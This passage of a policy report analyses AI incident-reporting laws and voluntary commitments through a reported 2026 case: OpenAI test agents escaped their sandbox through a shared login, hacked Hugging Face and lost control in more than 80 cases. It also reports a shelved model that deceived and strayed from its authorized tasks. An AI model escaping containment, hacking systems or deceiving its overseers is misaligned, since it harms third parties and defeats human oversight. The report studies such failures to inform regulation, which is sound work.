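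| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Due, counting from May 26 | Due, counting from July 5 | Due, counting from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguably yes, for deception | June 10 | July 20 | August 4 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not in force; same definition as California | May 29 | July 8 | July 23 |
| H.R. 9477 | Yes, if Commerce had designated the models | June 2 | July 12 | July 27 |
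| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | May 29 | July 8 | July 23 |
| S. 2938 | No | None | None | None |

For the attack on OpenAI's own computers, counting from July 19, each deadline would be one day earlier than in the last column.

It is less clear whether the earlier deadlines would have applied. OpenAI reported that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Under H.R. 9477, the company could therefore argue that it did not yet believe anything reportable had happened. That argument is weaker under the FRONTIER Act, whose deadline depends on the facts a company has. Courts usually treat what employees learn on the job as their employer's knowledge, and the responders had found an unauthorized administrator account.

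Several of the May episodes happened during training runs, and the FRONTIER Act may not cover a model still in training.

### What a report would have added

If the deadline were counted from July 20, a report would have given the government little information that was not already public. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would have fallen two days after OpenAI's public announcement, and the Act requires only a short report. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, described in Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's later technical report was far more detailed than either bill would require. H.R. 9477 would have given the Commerce Department until August 26 to notify Congress of a report filed on July 27. The outside researchers published their findings that same day.

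Neither bill would have led to the researchers' study of how the agents reasoned and cooperated, which helps explain why so many joined in. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The closest provision in the federal bills is in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department order a new outside assessment of a very large developer after an incident.

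But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the attack of July 19. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The outside evidence is therefore stronger on the agents' behavior than on the company's. Under H.R. 9477, OpenAI would have had to describe the safeguard failures to the government, and the Commerce Department could have subpoenaed records to check whether the company had reported on time.

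A mandate might have added more by revealing incidents that got less attention. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If the allegation is true, the FRONTIER Act could have required dozens of reports from one company, a manageable number for a federal office. Mission Local noted that Reuters had also linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

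Official reports could also prevent confusion about basic facts. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release about a demand by 15 states, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the main model was for internal research only. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive a report that had to specify whether an incident involved internal use.

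### Could any rule have prevented it?

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by July 20, so a report whose deadline was counted from that date could not have prevented or shortened it.

An earlier report might have helped. If the FRONTIER Act had required one by July 8, the Commerce Department would have had three days to act before agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing on July 7. But the Secretary could have ordered the company to stop only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and that finding would have been hard to justify when the agents had so far damaged only OpenAI's own systems. A report due on May 29 would have given the department six weeks to act, but it would have described a much less alarming event.

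The duty to report might have mattered more inside OpenAI. The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 would have had to ask whether the agents' behavior was reportable, and someone senior would probably have had to approve the answer. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The duty would help in this way only if on-call staff could quickly apply the definition of a reportable incident, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of "loss of control" is not clear enough for that.

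Outside review of the test environment is a more direct way to prevent a breakout. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could have pointed out that many sandboxes shared one login for the download service, and recommended a change. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. The audits might have found the shared login, but a shutdown switch would not have helped until someone realized the agents had escaped.

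Testing under S. 2938 would have carried a similar danger. The break-in happened because a developer removed safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability, and the Energy Department's testers would need to do much the same. The bill sets no standard for containing the models they test.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one executive's view that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost. Monitoring alone may not be enough, because OpenAI kept testing after its tools raised an alert on June 27 and resumed within two days of a second alert on July 5. The company says the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected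 the break-in, so requiring them in testing too might have stopped it. A rule could also require a company to pause after an escape until someone outside the team had checked the repairs, but none of the laws or bills compared here does so.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

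The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53's reporting duty, which is unsurprising because another state office had already said that the break-in was not reportable. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a statute on public nuisances. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could have supported a different SB 53 claim, that it violated its published framework, but those policies may not be part of the framework.

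Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, a defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled, it would owe $2.5 billion, far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

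OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Breakouts at other companies support his point that the problem is widespread, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

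The use restriction in H.R. 9477 would probably not have blocked California's suit against OpenAI, because much of the complaint draws on the company's public statements and what it told the attorney general. If the state wins, the judge could order the company to report future incidents, but the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

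## What do mandatory reporting systems elsewhere show?

Companies in several U.S. industries already have to tell the government when something goes wrong. Their records suggest that a legal duty can produce many reports, but some arrive very late and officials don't always act on them. Aviation has a short list of compulsory reports and a much larger voluntary program that protects the people who report to it.

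### Aviation

*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR) requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. Most of the listed incidents leave little room for dispute, such as a fire in flight, a landing on the wrong runway, or the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. Some are near misses, such as when a crew has to obey a collision-avoidance alert to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. After an accident, the operator must file a written report within 10 days and must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes or releases them.

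U.S. civil aircraft have roughly 1,200 accidents a year, mostly in small private planes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates them and publishes its findings, but it can't fine an airline or write safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both.

The voluntary program grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA asked NASA, which had no part in enforcement, to design and run one, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. The Aviation Safety Reporting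 System opened in April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days avoids a fine or a suspended license, although the FAA can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days. Staff remove identifying details and eventually destroy the original, and NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

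The program now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. It has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles International Airport to plan a larger painted X in a better position. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the program has prevented.

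Pilot reports and tracking data did not prevent the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that just one of several reporting programs had received about 18 pilot reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes there. Automated tracking showed that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month.

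Most of those encounters were not emergencies. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in 85 of 15,214 cases, or about 26 a year, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. Pilots may therefore have reported a good share of the worst encounters, though nobody has shown that their reports describe the same events.

The FAA had both kinds of evidence. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Homendy said the reviewers had looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and much less at how dangerous each event was. The airport's tower staff had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as a hotspot, but others in the FAA resisted their proposals to change the helicopter charts. The Commerce Department could make the same mistake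 with AI incidents if it checked each report only for violations.

### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in certain ways. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the roughly 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed from September 2019 through December 2022, about 3,600 a day. According to Physician's Weekly, the reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and included 13,587 reports of deaths, about 1.6 million of injuries and 2.9 million of malfunctions.

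Only 71 percent of the reports could be confirmed as on time. Some accounts of the study made a stronger claim, including Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events*, whose headline described about a third of the events as past the deadline. But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, noted that the nearly 30 percent figure includes reports with missing dates. About 9 percent of all reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and these made up over two thirds of the reports known to be late. Reports known to be late were therefore under 14 percent of the total, and at least 15 percent lacked the dates needed to tell. A company can hide a missed deadline by leaving out a date, so the agency should reject reports with missing dates.

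A few manufacturers sent most of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The FDA could therefore fix much of the problem by pursuing them.

Everhart and colleagues could not count events that nobody reported. Congress's auditors tried to count such events in 1986 by studying hospitals, which then had no federal duty to report. They found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Four years later, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

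Despite these gaps, the database's reports from manufacturers and others are the most common source of information behind the FDA's safety warnings about devices, according to Healthcare Purchasing News.

### Automated driving

Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since June 2021 required certain companies to report crashes involving technology that drives the car by itself or Level 2 technology, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a crash must be reported if the technology was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone died or went to the hospital.

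NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 crashes of self-driving vehicles and 392 of Level 2 vehicles, the first national count of either. Tesla accounted for 273 of the Level 2 crashes, but it also had many of these cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker that learned about crashes only from customers' complaints would have had fewer to report.

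The order's best-known failure involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The agency fined the company $1.5 million. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid another $500,000. An AI developer could also leave out the worst part of an incident, so officials need access to the logs as well as the developer's description.

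In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reported that from June 16 a company no longer had to report a crash that another company had already reported. The change removes useless paperwork but makes raw totals hard to compare over time. If a carmaker, a software supplier and an operator had each reported the same 30 crashes, the number of reports would fall from 90 to 30 without the cars becoming safer.

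The order was due to expire in April 2026 while NHTSA worked on a permanent rule. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the agency then sought comments by June 25 on extending and modifying the reporting requirement. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work.

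### The denominator problem

A count of crashes says little about safety unless it is divided by the distance driven:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ miles driven

The 2021 order required companies to report crashes but not the total miles their vehicles drove, so its data alone could not show which company was safer. For example, a company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has 2 crashes per million miles. A rival with 5 crashes in 1 million miles has fewer crashes but a higher rate, 5 per million.

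Even when the mileage is known, comparisons based on a small number of crashes can be misleading. If the two fleets were equally safe, the smaller one would have at least 5 of the 25 crashes about 7 percent of the time by chance. The type of driving matters too, because a million miles on an empty highway is easier than a million miles in San Francisco.

AI has no single equivalent of miles. The right measure depends on the type of incident:

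| Incident | Possible equivalent of miles |
|---|---|
| An agent gets around its controls | Hours of unsupervised work, or actions such as running commands and sending messages |
| A model helps someone plan an attack | Requests on dangerous subjects |
| Someone steals model weights | Number of sites that hold the weights, multiplied by years |

If the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI happened in 10 million test runs, the rate was about 8 per million. A competitor with 10 such cases in 200,000 runs would have a higher rate, 50 per million, but might look much better in the news. Incident reports alone would not reveal this difference, so developers would also have to report how much they use their agents, including in months without incidents.

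Hours are a poor measure for comparing agents of different speeds, since a faster agent can do more damage in an hour. Actions are probably better, but a company could lower its incident rate by having agents perform millions of trivial tasks. Officials should therefore ask for separate totals for tests and customer use, and for agents with and without internet access.

They also need a rule for whether an attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, counts as one incident or hundreds.

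A company with a low incident rate can still cause a lot of harm if its agents are widely used. The company with 20 crashes is safer per mile, but it may still have hurt more people.

### Cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, is the closest model for the AI bills. It requires organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. But these duties don't begin until CISA issues a final rule, which it still hadn't done more than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law.

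The CIRCIA mandate to report cyber incidents has produced no results to measure because its rule is not final. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. The government then moved the date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and later to September. The rule reached the White House for review on October 1, but the draft's text was not public, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The review was still pending on November 10, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

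The law's reach is one source of trouble. The Record reported CISA's estimate that more than 316,000 organizations would file 210,525 reports over a decade, at a total cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. That is about $12,000 per report.

The definition of an incident is also hard to settle. According to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, companies complained in June that the proposed criteria, such as a "substantial loss" of confidentiality, would bring CISA too many reports of little value. CISA repeatedly asked them for specific wording. Companies also worried that a collection of reports on their unfixed weaknesses would attract hackers.

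H.R. 9477 carries a similar risk because it would cover no one until the Commerce Department designated developers, and setting the criteria could take longer than the 180 days allowed. A rule for a few AI companies should be easier to write than one for 316,000 organizations, though. Congress could reduce the risk by including a default threshold that takes effect if the department misses its deadline.

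CIRCIA provides a model for protecting companies that report. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* explains that other agencies generally can't use information "obtained solely through" a report in an enforcement case. The word "solely" suggests that they could still use the same facts if they got them from another source. The use restriction in H.R. 9477 is less clear on this point.

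### The European Union's rule for AI

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to belong to this group.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

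| Harm connected with the model | First report due after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

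Developers must also update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code gives a company twice as long to report a death as a break-in. The shorter deadline for break-ins makes sense because a break-in may still be spreading when the company discovers it, and a quick report gives officials a chance to warn the next target. Unlike the U.S. state laws, the Code also covers stolen weights whether or not anyone gets hurt.

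The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the five-day category. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so OpenAI might have had to report it only because one of the two models involved was commercial.

The duty to report began in August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce it until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few months of enforcement is too little to show whether the deadlines work. Even later, outsiders may find this hard to judge, since neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish the reports.

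### Features of the more useful systems

| System | What triggers a report | Protection from penalties | Who analyzes the reports | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, compulsory | Accidents and a list of specific incidents | No waiver for accidents | NTSB, which can't punish anyone | The board's findings |
| Aviation, voluntary | Anything a reporter thinks is a safety problem | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations | NASA, which can't punish anyone | Many reports, without names |
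| Medical devices | A possible link to death or serious injury, or certain malfunctions | No similar waiver | FDA, which also enforces the rules | A database of reports |
| Automated driving | Crashes that meet set criteria | No similar waiver | NHTSA, which also enforces the rules | A database of crashes |
| Cyber, not yet in force | Broad measures of impact (proposed) | Limits on use in enforcement | CISA | Reports exempt from disclosure |

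These systems differ in too many ways to show exactly what each feature contributes, but a narrow definition of a reportable incident seems to matter most when reporting is compulsory. A pilot can easily tell whether there was a fire on board, while CISA has spent years defining a serious cyber incident. NASA can accept reports of almost anything because nobody faces a penalty for failing to report and its staff pick out the important reports.

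Some evidence suggests that protecting people who report incidents encourages reporting. Air traffic controllers rarely used NASA's system until the FAA gave them their own voluntary safety program. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that controllers' reports then rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent of the reports NASA received each year, and NASA officials thought the reports also became more candid. But NASA had begun receiving copies of reports from the new program, so some of the increase may reflect a change in where controllers' reports went.

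The collision near Reagan National is good evidence for having a separate analyst. The FAA ran the control tower, set the helicopter routes and judged whether its own data showed a problem. The NTSB, which had none of these roles, found the pattern within weeks of the crash. It has since recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters, so that airlines and others can look for patterns themselves.

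Both AI reporting bills would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would also help enforce the rules and has a general mission to promote American business. Neither bill would create a public database like NASA's. Congress could copy aviation more closely by paying an agency with no power over AI developers to analyze the reports and publish the lessons.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

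*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a compulsory system for AI that draws on those used in aviation and nuclear power. Some parts of those systems will not transfer easily to AI.

The biggest difference is that far fewer companies develop frontier AI. The FDA receives reports from thousands of manufacturers, so it can notice that one brand of pump fails more often than the others. If frontier developers filed 100 reports a year, that would be about as many as NASA receives in seven hours, and one unusually honest company could account for half of them. Officials would learn little from statistics and would have to investigate individual cases in depth, as the NTSB does, which would be feasible with so few reports.

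Investigators of AI incidents also lack an agreed set of causes to look for. When an engine fails, investigators can compare the broken part with a sound one. NASA sorts its reports into standard categories, and Mascellino reported that CISA's new form uses a common vocabulary for hackers' techniques. AI has no categories as settled as these. One expert might blame the Hugging Face break-in on the agents' training, another on the disabled safeguards, and a third on the shared login, and each would recommend a different fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) said the field was still in the early stages of developing ways to share and report this kind of information.

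Lessons about AI may also go out of date sooner than lessons about aviation. An airline may fly the same type of plane for 30 years, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers for decades. Developers often replace AI models within months. Reports will stay useful longer if they describe features that successive models share, such as the monitoring software or the design of the test environment.

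Finally, aviation's waiver protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake keeps her license, even if her airline objects to the report. The AI bills put the duty to report on companies, so an engineer who noticed a problem would usually have to persuade managers to report it, or risk her job by going to the government herself.

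## Is voluntary disclosure enough?

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but they have not promised to publish the auditors' findings or report incidents. Companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and their public documents often omit what outsiders most need to know. But they have shown some restraint without a law, most clearly in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release because it did badly in safety tests.

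### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which cites Semafor and Politico. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

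The accord is one page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
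- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

None of these layers requires publishing findings or reporting incidents to the government. The auditor's reports go to the board. The four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But the public would have to take each company's word for what its auditor found.

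The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. A company that lies to the public about its safeguards can be sued for deception under consumer-protection law, as California is now suing OpenAI. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a statement was false, which is difficult when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls".

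The accord also had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several after meeting with the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. By then, it will also announce how it plans to introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is supposed to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The announcement of the plan is the only item a company has to make public.

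Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December 2026, receive the first report in 2028, and still keep its promise.

The accord's audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, but unlike the Act, the accord has no fines and no government minimum for the rules each company writes for itself. Two companies with very different standards could both pass.

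### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended these to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. They promised to have outsiders attack their models, to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. The 2026 accord has no equivalent of the promises to share information and report publicly, so it is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments, though it goes further on auditors and boards.

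*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. It scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

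The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, or about 8 of the 48 available points. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the accord.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses in public, and the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. The low scores on weight security are therefore weak evidence of poor security. But they do show a limit of voluntary promises, because outsiders can't tell a discreet company from a careless one, while an inspector with a right of access could.

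The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that tested its models with outside experts before 2023 would earn the same points as one that started because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, listing what they did for each one and whether it was new. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. The companies could publish it voluntarily at little cost.

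### What public documents leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. It was 37 in the first edition, in 2023.

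Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each. But the added companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. All four faced the same harder indicators, so the large differences between their losses suggest that Meta and OpenAI did fall behind. In some cases, a company had stopped publishing information that it used to disclose.

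IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than the public does. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

Voluntary disclosures often omit safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the public documents in which developers describe a model's training, abilities and risks. Technical categories appeared in over 90 percent of the cards, but categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

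Developers publish some safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, examined the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no model card, though their makers may have had safeguards they didn't describe.

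These individual cases show how much a voluntary promise depends on the company's own view of which models and releases it covers, though they don't show how often companies publish late. Since January 2026, California has required a report by the time a developer releases any new model above the compute threshold, so an "experimental" label would probably not excuse a delay. The requirement still would not cover most image generators.

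### Promises that change quietly

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public safety frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then checked whether readers would have learned of each significant change from the company's own account of the revision.

Suppose a company cuts the number of outside groups that test each model from three to one. The change is disclosed if the company announces the reduction, partially disclosed if it says only that it has "revised its approach to outside testing", and silent if it says nothing. Companies did not mention 30 percent of significant changes at all. The figure rises to 64 percent if partial disclosures are counted as silent.

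Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the stricter count, companies did not announce 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the improvements. If employees were only forgetting to list edits, they would presumably forget both kinds equally often, so the gap suggests that companies are more willing to announce improvements. Some weakenings may be reasonable, such as dropping a test that never worked, but readers can judge a change only if they know about it.

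The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. An AI system did most of the initial coding, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Repeated runs of the AI system produced mostly the same results, but they could all contain the same error.

A mandate would not automatically solve this problem. California requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to its framework, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same. As Zhu points out, a justification explains why the framework changed but does not necessarily list what changed. A company could say it had "adapted to new evidence" and leave readers to compare two long documents line by line.

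The remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Anthropic has voluntarily published one for each revision of its main safety framework since version 2.2. In one revision that Zhu examined in full, the redline showed all five significant changes, while the company's written summaries missed or only partly disclosed two of them. Congress could require redlines in the FRONTIER Act at almost no cost to companies, because any word processor can produce them.

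### OpenAI shelves a model

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

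No federal law required OpenAI to run those tests or act on them. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product for safety. S. 2938 would not have done better, because it would let a developer release a model that failed the government's tests.

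The decision is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is reliable, because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff's safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If both reports are right, the company heeded warnings only after a public failure, and a rule should work before one too.

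Outsiders also could not check how badly the model had done on the tests, or whether earlier models had passed them. H.R. 9477 might have given the government that information if the Commerce Department had designated the model. The bill excludes test behavior that doesn't reflect real use, but OpenAI could hardly have relied on that exclusion after canceling the release because of the behavior.

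Other companies have also disclosed failures that no law required them to report. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without permission during tests, according to Mascellino, and Meta also disclosed an incident. These disclosures helped the public understand that the problem was not confined to OpenAI. But outsiders don't know how many incidents the companies left out, so they can't use the number of voluntary reports to work out what share of incidents companies disclose.

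### Why promises may not hold

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the accord because he thinks competition drives AI developers to make unsafe decisions. He told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risk.

Competition can keep companies from being careful even when they would all prefer to be. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model. An extra month of testing would cost a company $50 million but save it $100 million, on average, by preventing accidents. If only one company takes the extra month, it loses $300 million in profit to its rival.

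| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Gains $50 million | Loses $250 million |
| Company doesn't test | Gains $300 million | Gains nothing |

Both companies would be better off if both tested than if neither did, but each makes $250 million more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. A mutual promise doesn't remove this incentive if either company can break it unnoticed. A penalty of more than $250 million would remove it if the government usually caught violations. The fines in the federal bills might be too small. At $1 million a day, a company would pay only $30 million for skipping a month of testing.

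Basu quotes Huang as answering that "safety is how trust is earned." If customers paid enough extra for a well-tested model, the market would solve the problem without a law. In the example, the careful company would need to earn more than $250 million in additional profit. Some business customers probably pay for safety, but they first need to know which company is more careful.

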